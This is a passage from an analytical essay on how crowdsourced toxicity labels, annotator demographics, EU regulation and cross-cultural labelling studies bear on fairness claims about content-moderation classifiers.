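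Neither descriptive nor prescriptive annotation shows that a policy is fair. If a platform banned the word "queer" in all contexts, annotators could apply the ban with perfect consistency, but it would still silence people who use the word for themselves. Prescriptive annotation at least puts the rule in writing, where others can challenge it. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the process.

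High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. The 20 annotators with detailed guidelines may have shared a misreading, since the experiment measured whether they agreed with one another, not whether a court or a platform's policy team would agree with them. The experiment gives some hope that people can learn to apply a platform's policy. It gives less hope for criminal law because, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

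### Specifying the test before collecting labels

Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, list what an evaluator should settle before building a test set for a subjective task such as toxicity:

1. The definition of bias and the measure for it.
2. The characteristics of people that influence their opinions or that need protection, such as age or gender.
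3. The mix of people whose opinions the test set should contain.
4. The mix of texts, which should resemble what the system will meet in use.
5. The number of labels each text needs from each kind of person.
6. How to recruit workers who fit these targets, and how to replace those who leave.
7. What to publish, including the targets, the reasons for them, and how far the actual data fell short.

They checked Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments against the list and found that the data met few of the requirements. For example, 1,862 of the workers were between 18 and 30 years old and only 30 were over 60, too few to measure reliably how well a classifier serves older people.

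Balayn and Bozzon trained one classifier on majority votes and another on individual workers' labels together with information about the workers, then measured how evenly each predicted different people's opinions. The second classifier was more even when they grouped workers by how often they disagreed with the majority, but the first was more even when they grouped them by age, gender and education. An evaluator who chooses the grouping after seeing the results could therefore declare either classifier fairer.

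Balayn and Bozzon want crowd workers to be an accurate proxy for the system's end users. This makes the users' opinions the reference judgement, which suits the decision to hide a comment. For the ban, the referral and the screening, the evaluator would have to change the third item by replacing the mix of users with people who can apply the relevant policy or law.

### The argument against using crowd labels unchanged

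The case against taking an existing set of crowd labels and using it to certify a high-stakes classifier has five premises:

1. A fairness score counts the classifier's mistakes, and a mistake is a disagreement with the label. The score therefore says something about a decision only insofar as the labels match the reference judgement for that decision.
2. In high-stakes decisions, the reference judgement usually comes from a written policy or from the law.
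3. Crowd workers who get a short definition of toxicity mostly record their own views.
4. Those views sometimes differ from the policy or the law, and they may differ more often for comments about some groups than for others.
5. Nobody has measured this difference for the deployment in question.

It follows that the score alone cannot show that the classifier is fair in that deployment.

The first premise follows from how the tests work. The second holds for three of the four decisions above. The third premise rests largely on one small experiment, though it is consistent with the loose instructions and frequent disagreement in the toxicity data.

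The fourth premise is likely to be the most disputed. If workers almost always labelled comments as the policy team would, the score would be nearly right even if nobody had consulted the policy. Reclaimed slurs and the different legal treatment of a hijab and a baseball cap are reasons to expect the two groups to disagree, but they don't show how often. The evaluator can find out by having qualified people relabel a sample, which would also remove the fifth premise. So the argument is only against relying on unchecked labels, which might still pass the check.

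A bad score against crowdsourced labels is stronger evidence about a classifier's fairness than a good score. A classifier that rates "Some people are gay" as toxic is wrong under any defensible policy, and crowd labels are enough to reveal the mistake. But a classifier may score well because it has learned the same errors that the labels contain.

### Are ordinary people the right judges of offence?

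A defender of crowd labels can reply that experts have no special knowledge of what is offensive. On this view, a comment is offensive if ordinary people find it offensive, so they are the right judges, and a panel of lawyers or activists would only substitute its own taste for theirs.

Ordinary people's judgement is largely the right standard for deciding whether to hide a comment. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity refers to people's reactions, and Röttger and colleagues accept that comparing a classifier's output with the spread of opinion can help estimate how acceptable users would find it. But the people who matter here are those who use the site. A pool of young American crowdworkers may be a poor guide to what drives readers away from a newspaper in Kenya.

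A majority vote may also be the wrong way to combine annotators' reactions. Suppose a comment would drive away nearly every gay reader but not bother anyone else. Most annotators would call it non-toxic, even though the definition of toxicity concerns whether a comment makes people leave the discussion. If toxicity depends on people's reactions, as the defender claims, that is a reason to count those readers separately.

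In the other three decisions, offensiveness is the wrong question. Police need to know whether someone is in danger, and an employer needs to know whether it may lawfully reject an applicant. Even if a nationwide poll proved that people find a post disgusting, it would not answer either question.

Juries are perhaps the best support for the reply, since some legal systems let lay people decide very serious cases. But jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and deliberate before they vote, while a crowd worker typically sees one comment and brief instructions. The comparison therefore supports giving lay annotators much more context and training, rather than using the labels as they are.

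One could also reply, on democratic grounds, that the public should have a say in what platforms forbid. This is a good reason to consult the public when writing a policy. But once the policy exists, a person facing a ban can reasonably expect the platform to apply its published rule, not the personal views of whoever labeled the training data.

### What EU law requires

Neither of the two main EU laws in this area prescribes who must label data. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates content moderation, and its rules on expertise concern the people who handle decisions and reports:

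- Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user which law or which of its own terms the user broke, and whether it used automated means. A toxicity score alone is neither a law nor a term, so the platform has to identify a reference judgement anyway.
- Under Article 20, users of online platforms can complain about such decisions, including those that cut off their earnings. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.
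- Article 22 gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers". These are organisations that have shown a national regulator that they have particular expertise in detecting illegal content, are independent of platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively.
- Article 42 makes very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, publish the qualifications and linguistic expertise of their moderators. They must also break down the number of moderators and the accuracy of their automated tools by official EU language.

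Article 42 requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of expertise. Small companies are largely exempt from Articles 20 and 22. The Act's introductory text suggests that a newspaper's comment section may be too minor a feature to make the newspaper an online platform, in which case the right to complain under Article 20 would not cover the hidden comment. For police referrals, Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, a threshold that most toxic comments fall far below.

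The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Its high-risk list covers specific uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and migration, and does not include toxicity classification for ordinary content moderation. The European Commission's draft describes the list as exhaustive, so a classifier that helps to end a creator's income can fall outside it. The boundary is less clear where a platform also gives people work. The draft treats a system that ranks self-employed service providers for customers as high-risk because the ranking affects their access to assignments, and a lawyer might argue that banning a provider has the same effect.

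The same classifier can become part of a high-risk system when someone builds it into a tool for another purpose. The Commission's draft places the job and visa tools described above on the high-risk list, along with police software that monitors posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation. The draft treats components that work together for such a purpose as one system, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself take that system off the list. Software that scans anonymised posts to learn what people think of an employer stays off the list because nobody uses it to select applicants. OpenAI's referrals probably fall outside the law enforcement entries too, since these cover systems used by police or on their behalf, and the company appears to make the referrals on its own initiative.

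High-risk systems must comply with Article 10 on data. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page includes labelling among the practices a provider must manage. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For toxicity labels, this comes close to requiring them to name the reference judgement. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

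Article 10 does not mention annotators' nationality or training, so it doesn't settle whether Spanish posts labelled by American workers meet the geographical requirement. For a subjective task, the better reading seems to be that the requirement covers the labels as well as the posts. Labels are part of the data, and if American workers misread Spanish insults, the test set contains errors specific to its setting. A provider could still argue that the data meet the requirement because the posts are Spanish.

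None of this binds providers yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for systems on the high-risk list until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Evaluators whose classifiers are not high-risk can already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, under the same regulation's new Article 4a, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a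 does not oblige anyone to carry out such checks on these classifiers.

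## Finding out who the workers were

After deciding whose judgement should count, an evaluator needs to find out how closely the labellers resemble those people. "Crowd workers" is too vague for this. In 2016, a task on Mechanical Turk would have reached mostly Americans, while the same task on CrowdFlower, whose workers labelled the Wikipedia comments, could have reached more people in Venezuela than in the United States.

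### How payment shaped two platforms

Until 2019, Mechanical Turk paid workers in the US and India in cash and everyone else in Amazon gift cards. Posch, Bleier and colleagues think this is probably why so few people from other countries joined (*Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, 2022). In 2019 Amazon extended cash payments to 25 more countries, but only for workers with a US bank account, and the mix of countries hardly changed.

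Ipeirotis (2010), in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, found that about 50% of workers were in the US and 40% in India. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) ran the most thorough later survey, reported in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. From March 2015 to July 2017, they posted a half-minute questionnaire every 15 minutes and paid five cents per response. Of the 39,461 workers who answered, 75% were in the US, 16% in India, 1.1% in Canada and 0.7% in Britain. Indian workers were more willing than others to take the survey, and correcting for this lowers their share to 10–14%.

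The share of workers who were American also changed over the day, from about 90% at midnight UTC to about 45% at 10:00 UTC, when most Americans were asleep. If a paper reports only that its workers came from Mechanical Turk, readers can't tell what share of them were American.

The Americans on the platform were not typical Americans either. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* compares US workers on Mechanical Turk with all employed adults in the country, using data from 2015:

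| | Mechanical Turk workers | All employed adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college degree | 51% | 36% |
| Are under 50 | 88% | 66% |
| Are white | 77% | 65% |
| Have a household income of $75,000 or less | 74% | 47% |

CrowdFlower left part of the payment process to partner websites, which gave workers more ways to collect their money and probably explains its more international pool. It became Figure Eight in 2018 and part of Appen in 2019, so dataset papers refer to it by three names. Posch and colleagues surveyed its workers in ten countries in 2016 and again in 2017, and kept 11,946 responses. They sought the same number of people in each country, so their survey doesn't measure each country's share of the pool. But they cite a small 2015 study in which 2.8% of workers were American, and they report that Venezuela produced 18.5% of the site's traffic when their survey began.

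In all ten countries, most workers were between 18 and 34. This fits the Wikipedia data, in which Balayn and Bozzon found very few workers over 60. Men were the majority everywhere except in the US and the Philippines.

### How few people may do most of the work

Amazon advertised a workforce of more than 500,000. Difallah and colleagues estimated the real size with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks n₁ animals, releases them, and later catches n₂ animals, of which m carry a mark. If all animals are equally easy to catch, the size of the population is

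N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June, 2,828 answered it, of whom 593 had also answered in April. With these counts, the formula gives an estimated total of about 13,400 workers.

This estimate is far too low because most workers took part rarely and a few took part constantly. The most active workers tend to appear in both months, which raises m and lowers the estimate. When Difallah and colleagues gave each worker a separate probability of taking part, the estimate rose to about 178,800 people over the whole period, with only about 2,450 available at any one time.

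The number of people who labeled a dataset doesn't show whose opinions it contains. Suppose 500 workers supply 10,000 labels, but 25 of them supply half. Those 25 average 200 labels each, and the others about 10. If the 25 share a dislike of some dialect, the dataset will reflect it.

### What filters do to a pool

Requesters, the people and companies who post tasks, narrow the pool further. Pew Research Center found that 19% of task groups on Mechanical Turk were open only to people in the US. Among academic requesters the figure was 39%.

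Other filters can exclude more workers from some countries than from others, even if they aren't based on country. Mechanical Turk was available only in English, and Posch and colleagues ran their CrowdFlower survey in English in every country. They included four attention checks, most of which told workers to pick a particular answer on a scale. In the first round, 20% of Americans and 55% of Indonesians failed at least one. This reduced the sample from 900 people in each country to 721 Americans and 401 Indonesians, a split of roughly 64 to 36. The researchers suggest that weaker English may have tempted some workers to answer at random. The filter may still be right, since someone who can't follow an English comment shouldn't judge whether it is toxic, but the requester should know how it changed the mix of countries.

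The evidence on pay is thinner. Pew Research Center varied the reward for its survey and found only minor differences in who answered. But that experiment included only Americans, and a flat rate is worth more in some countries than in others. When Posch and colleagues offered ten cents, workers in Mexico and India rated the pay 4.1 out of 5 relative to other tasks, while German workers in the second round rated it 3.3. Platforms also set very different minimums. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) lists one cent per task for Mechanical Turk, $6.50 an hour for Connect, and $8 an hour for Prolific.

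Many requesters also set an approval threshold, which admits only workers whose past submissions were nearly always accepted. But requesters seldom reject anything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found an approval rate of about 99.7% in the records of 408 Prolific workers. If that is typical, a threshold of 95% excludes few established workers. Requiring a minimum number of completed tasks has a stronger effect. Dorner and colleagues, for example, required more than 5,000, which restricted their study to the small and very active part of the pool.

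*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label text with help from a language model, restricted recruitment to workers who lived in the US or UK, spoke English as their first language, had an approval rating of at least 95% and had attended college. Each condition is easy to defend, but many of a classifier's users would fail at least one. A qualification test then narrows the group further.

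### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and closed the platform on 30 September. It gave no specific reason, according to *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026). The notice to workers, quoted by former worker Kauffman in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), refers only to an internal assessment.

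Existing datasets therefore reflect a pool of workers that nobody can sample again. If someone now uses Prolific to repeat Dorner and colleagues' study and gets different answers, the cause could be different people, different screening or several years of social change. Researchers can no longer rule out the change of platform by repeating the study on the original one.

Repeating a study with the same workers was already hard. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of the workers left about every 400 days, which would leave about 6% after four and a half years. But new workers arrived at about the same rate, so a researcher could still recruit from the same platform under the same rules.

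Some owners of older datasets never recorded when their workers took part. They may be able to recover some of these dates from their Mechanical Turk transaction history, which will stay available until 28 January 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026).

### Where labelling has moved

TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as newer companies that recruit people to help train AI models. A vendor that manages the work usually picks the workers too. Goyal and colleagues, for example, supplied screening questions, and the vendor took the highest scorers. The customer may never learn who the workers were. A company that wants to make a fairness claim later should have the vendor agree in the contract, before the work starts, to report workers' countries, languages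 and number of labels. Otherwise outsiders may be unable to trace a bias to its cause, as happened with Perspective.

More is known about Prolific, which is popular with academic researchers. Identity checks limit its pool much as payment options limited Mechanical Turk's. According to its *Verifying your identity FAQ*, workers need an identity document from their country of residence and can sign up in 40 countries and territories, none of them in Africa or South Asia. The company also invites some people from elsewhere. Of the 109 fluent English speakers sampled for *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 28.4% were British, 27.5% American and 8.3% South African, with 2.8% each from India and Kenya. Sehgal and colleagues put the number of active workers at 101,954 in the US, 53,504 in the UK and 12,785 in Canada.

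Applicants must also pass more than 50 identity and behaviour checks, and 55% do, according to the company (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*). Sinha gives no breakdown by country, although the results of Posch and colleagues' attention checks suggest one would be useful. Prolific also keeps a waiting list and invites people from it according to which demographics and skills are in demand. The make-up of the pool therefore depends partly on what other customers have asked for.

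For US studies, Prolific can match a sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but it had trouble finding enough people over 65 for a sample of nearly 5,000 in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). Matching on these traits also doesn't guarantee a match on others. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a US sample from Prolific with one from the polling company Ipsos. The Prolific workers were more liberal, and 36% of them had no religion, compared with 22% in the Ipsos sample. An evaluator testing a classifier on comments about Muslims or Christians would want to know this, whether or not the difference changes the labels.

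Many of these workers are no longer ordinary lay people. Sinha counts more than 11,000 specialists in AI annotation on Prolific, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) warns that experienced annotators who are paid to be attentive may not behave like real users. If the reference judgement is that of a newspaper's readers, someone who has rated thousands of chatbot answers may be a poor substitute for a reader.

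### Answers that may not be judgements

It was often doubtful, at least in Mechanical Turk's last years, whether a label from the site recorded what somebody thought of a comment. This section has so far assumed that it did.

Kay gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to reject the other, so answers to the two should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated on Connect and Prolific, but 26 of the 27 had a significant positive correlation on Mechanical Turk. The correlation for the pair about talking was −0.56 on Connect, −0.48 on Prolific and +0.46 on Mechanical Turk. Random clicking would only pull a correlation towards zero, so many Mechanical Turk workers must have given much the same answer to everything, for example by choosing "agree" all the way down the page.

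Kay then recruited 600 workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Again, 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated. Common checks for careless answers removed 61% of these workers, but about a quarter of the pairs still had a significant positive correlation.

Kay collected these data in 2024, using a personality questionnaire rather than a labelling task, and acknowledges that samples from many years earlier may be better. Dorner and colleagues' workers had to pass a test on the labelling task itself, so Kay's result doesn't show that their labels are worthless. It suggests that the test protected their data more than the approval threshold did. A dataset that relied on a threshold alone, and whose labels date from the platform's last years, needs separate evidence that its workers read the comments.

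Workers may also pass the question to a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with the same filters for country and approval rate. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific respondents for using a language model, and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk respondents. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

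Sehgal and colleagues have the best evidence on how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT, because they checked chat histories instead of relying on workers' own reports or detection software. The histories were donated by 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the researchers matched them with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Figures that count workers instead of submissions are much higher, which is compatible with the 1% if many workers use language models only occasionally. In the same data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use language models for open-ended questions.

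The figure of 1% could be too low, since most of these workers also used other chatbots, or too high, since people who rarely use ChatGPT were not in the sample. It is also an average over all kinds of studies, and a labelling job could do worse for several reasons:

- Workers used ChatGPT more often in longer studies, and labelling jobs can be long.
- About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats like those of toxicity labels. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions.
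- Just 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of them labels thousands of comments, the damage to that dataset could be far greater than 1%.

Requesters can't count on the threat of rejection to keep workers from using AI. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

### Reading a dataset's documentation

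An evaluator considering an existing set of labels should look for seven things in the paper, the data files and any datasheet. The right-hand column gives the consequence of each one being missing.

| What to look for | What the evaluator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Workers' countries | Tell whether anybody from the place of deployment judged the comments |
| Workers' languages, and the language of the instructions | Tell a difference of opinion from a misunderstanding |
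| Filters and tests, and how many people failed them | Work out who is missing, or recruit similar people again |
| Number of annotators, in total and per comment | Estimate how much of a result is due to chance |
| Number of labels from each annotator | Tell whether a few people supplied most of the data |
| Every individual label, with a code for the person who gave it | Count the votes of one group separately, replace majority vote with another rule, or remove a careless worker |
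| Dates of labelling | Link the labels to what is known about the platform at that time, or judge whether they are out of date |

Individual labels are the most useful of these because they let the evaluator redo the analysis. Suppose ten people label the same 20 comments, and each comment ends up with a toxicity fraction of 0.6. The same six people may have called every comment toxic while the other four called none of them toxic, or the six may have changed from comment to comment. The first pattern suggests two camps with a stable disagreement (or six people who clicked "toxic" without reading), while the second looks more like uncertainty about each comment. The evaluator needs to know who gave which label to tell the patterns apart, and also needs the workers' demographics to find out whether the four dissenters have something in common.

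Publishing all this carries a privacy risk. A worker's age, ethnicity, country and job could together identify them, especially if few similar people took part. Random codes and broad categories, such as ten-year age bands, reduce the risk but make the data less detailed. For the most sensitive traits, a dataset's owner could release only the totals for each group, or let outside researchers run their analyses without downloading the data.

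Researchers who collect labels through Prolific have little excuse for leaving out basic facts about the workers. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for studies in which people evaluate altered images, researchers can export each participant's age, sex, ethnicity, birthplace, residence, citizenship, fluent languages, and student and employment status. That list doesn't include religion or sexual orientation, so anyone who plans to test a classifier on comments about Muslims or gay people should ask workers about these traits directly, with an option not to answer, because it may be impossible to find out afterwards.

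If information about the workers is missing, the evaluator can ask the dataset's creators, who may still have the raw files. Otherwise, the evaluator can make a rough guess from the platform and the year. An unfiltered task on Mechanical Turk in 2016 probably had a mostly American workforce that was younger and better educated than the country as a whole. Most CrowdFlower workers that year were probably not American. These guesses describe the whole pool, but the people who took a particular task may have been quite different, because the mix varied a lot by hour and a few workers did most of the work. If even the platform is unknown, the labels can't support a claim about how any particular group would judge the comments unless members of that group relabel a sample.

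## Testing whether country and identity change the labels

A worker pool with too many young Americans distorts a fairness test only if other people would have labelled the comments differently. Researchers check this by giving the same comments to several groups and comparing their labels. On average the groups differ little, but they differ a lot on some comments. However, most studies collect only three to five labels per comment from each group, and two panels that small often disagree by chance, even when they come from the same population.

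### Comparing countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge whether 1,580 English posts were hateful. Most posts came from an existing collection with a North American slant. The researchers added 600 posts from the other four countries by searching for words that local people had named as hateful. Five people in each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

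The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from pairs of countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Agreement tended to be lower between countries that were further apart on an index of cultural distance.

To see how much of this disagreement was chance, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country. Pairs of countries agreed less than these random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average, so the effect of country is probably real, but it is small. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation can be at most about one percentage point, so the random groups must have disagreed on at least 18% of posts, compared with 21% for pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26%, roughly 5 to 7 points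 more than expected by chance.

Part of that excess may come from how the annotators were recruited rather than from their country. The researchers recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through a service called Tictag, and everyone else on Prolific. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, but the study can't distinguish how Singaporeans in general label from how the kind of person who works for Tictag does.

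In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the world but had fewer people rate each comment. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets on a five-point scale. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

On some comments, the regional majorities split four to four. In one of these, the commenter asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Majorities in the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America and North America called it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) did not. This doesn't look like a split between religious and secular societies, and with as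 few as three raters per region, some of the majorities could be due to chance.

Davani and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with others in their own region and with people elsewhere, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest relative gap, at 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people elsewhere. In the Sinosphere both figures were 0.09. Region made some difference, but two people from the same region still agreed only slightly more often than chance. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, compared crowd ratings from 50 countries and found that ratings differed more between individuals than between countries.

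*D3CODE* probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments, because half of the comments it used had divided Jigsaw's original annotators. But it may understate how far the countries differ, because it admitted only people who reported reading and writing English very well. Such people in Egypt or Brazil may have more in common with American internet users than their neighbours do.

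### Language, local knowledge and moral outlook

Two countries' labels can differ because some annotators misread the English, lack local knowledge, or understand a comment but judge it by different moral views. An evaluator needs to know which, since a language test could address the first problem and an explanatory note the second, but neither would resolve a moral disagreement.

The evidence on language comes mostly from Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined comments that both native and non-native English speakers had labelled. Native speakers called 16.9% of them toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. The non-native speakers may have missed some insults, but the gap could also reflect differences in country or sex. The labellers were CrowdFlower workers, and native speakers on that platform came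 from different countries than the rest. The native speakers may also have included more women, since the platform's American workers, unlike most others, were mostly women. In Liu and colleagues' data, women called 16.4% of comments toxic and men 12.1%.

Liu and colleagues analysed the effects of workers' sex, age, education and language together. When the majority called a comment toxic, a worker's language had no significant effect on whether they agreed. Language had a small but significant effect on how workers labelled the remaining comments, and age had a clear effect on labels for both groups of comments. In two related datasets about personal attacks and aggression, language affected labels for both groups, so its effect isn't settled.

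Asking people whether they understood a comment doesn't reliably show whether they did. Annotators in *D3CODE* could choose "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. It seems unlikely that Americans understood American comments less well than Chinese readers did. The Americans may have been more willing to admit confusion, or better at noticing that they had missed a reference.

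The effect of local knowledge is easier to see in individual posts. One post in Lee and colleagues' study compares Black people to monkeys in a joke about planting trees in Harlem "for free public transit". Readers have to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood to understand it. Majorities in four countries called the post hateful, but the South African majority did not. Another post, from Britain, contained a slur for Travellers, and only the Australian majority found it harmless.

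Classifiers, like their annotators, can lack this kind of knowledge. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Mexico, the Philippines and Jamaica for words unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They put each word into 33 template sentences and sorted the words by how they changed Perspective's scores. Words like "muslim" raised the scores of otherwise mild sentences, while "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists, had only a weak effect.

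Ghosh and colleagues then tried to recruit 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were, with five ratings per word. In most countries the ratings matched the researchers' expectations. Indian raters, for example, found the insults that Perspective underrated more offensive than words like "muslim". But Nigerian raters found the supposedly underrated insults slightly less offensive than a set of words the researchers had expected to be fairly harmless, which included "feminist", "africans", "junkie" and "maggot". The researchers couldn't recruit any raters in Jamaica, so nobody checked the Jamaican words. A language model told to answer like a Jamaican would not fill this gap, because there would be no Jamaican answers to compare it with.

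The Nigerian result could reflect moral outlook rather than knowledge, since "feminist" is a common word. To look for such differences, Davani and colleagues gave their annotators a 36-statement questionnaire on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) later split the *D3CODE* annotators into two random halves and analysed each separately. How much a person valued protecting others from harm was the only personal characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. Sex, age and country did not, although some of them mattered in combination with other traits or with features of the text.

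An evaluator could separate knowledge from outlook more cleanly by giving half of the annotators in each country a short note that explains the local references and slang. If the gap between countries disappears among annotators who received the note, missing knowledge caused it. If the gap remains, outlook is the more likely cause, and the choice between the two countries' labels depends on the reference judgement.

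Local annotators don't always agree with each other. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, had three people in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria label 3,200 YouTube comments from their own country. The annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether its attitude was negative, positive or neutral. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. They reached no majority on attitude for 18.9% of the comments about gender in Nigeria, compared with 1.0% in India. One annotator might read "man must hustle" as a description and another as a rule about how men should behave.

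Each country had different comments and only three annotators, so these figures don't mean that Nigerians in general disagree more than Indians. But one Nigerian's label can't represent the Nigerian view, and a handful of people from the easiest part of a country to reach can't represent the whole country. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their Indian raters probably overrepresented the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs.

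### Comparing identity groups within one country

Goyal and colleagues ran the largest comparison of identity groups. They formed three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Every pool rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, with five ratings per comment. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

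The average differences were very small. The odds that a control rater chose a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was not statistically significant. The gaps were larger for some narrower questions. When raters judged whether a comment contained a threat, for example, the control pool's odds of saying so were 0.714 times those of the African American pool.

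But on just over 12% of the comments, each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. The differences went in each direction about equally often, so they nearly cancel out in the overall averages. The table shows four of the comments with the largest differences.

| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Specialised pool |
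|---|---|---|
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 80% | 0% of LGBTQ raters |
| A claim that homosexuality is a deviation from normal behaviour | 0% | 100% of LGBTQ raters |
| A complaint that Republicans accept insults to Black people but not to white women | 100% | 0% of African American raters |
| A pointed remark that a news story left out that the killer was Black and the victims white | 0% | 100% of African American raters |

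These examples are plausible. Someone who has heard the "just saying" tone before may recognise a hint that others miss, and someone with gay relatives may see nothing rude in worrying about them. But each percentage comes from five people, and the researchers chose the comments from the extreme end of a very large set.

Chance could account for much of the 12%. Suppose a comment divides the population evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", which are two points apart on the scale. The average ratings of two pools of five people from that population would differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. If only one person in five finds the comment toxic, this would happen about 4% of the time. Goyal and colleagues warn against reading the 12% as a statistically significant difference. They report that 71% of the comments with high disagreement mention identity, compared with about 50% of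 those on which the pools' averages were identical. This points towards a real effect, but 71% isn't much above what random selection would give, because two thirds of the whole set mentioned one of the two groups.

In a separate test, they checked the classifiers they had trained on each pool's ratings against template sentences, whose labels don't depend on anyone's vote. The table gives the BPSN AUC, the probability that a toxic sentence without the term scores higher than a harmless sentence that contains it.

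| Term | Trained on LGBTQ raters | Trained on African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| "queer" | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| "homosexual" | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| "muslim" | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The classifier trained on African American raters' labels could barely tell harmless sentences containing "homosexual" from toxic sentences without it, while the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels usually could. The LGBTQ-trained classifier also did better than the control classifier on all four terms, though only slightly on "gay". Recruiting raters from one minority group therefore didn't protect another. Goyal and colleagues report one classifier per rater pool, so some of the difference may come from chance in training, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 0.42 for "homosexual".

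Their tests on two other sets of comments ranked the three classifiers in opposite orders. On *HateCheck*, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ classifier had the highest AUC (0.792), followed by the control classifier (0.746) and the African American one (0.709). On Civil Comments, the African American classifier came first (0.914) and the LGBTQ one last (0.869). A developer who relied on the crowd labels in Civil Comments would have rejected the LGBTQ classifier, even though it was the best at recognising harmless mentions of gay people.

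### Outsiders who miss harm, and outsiders who see too much

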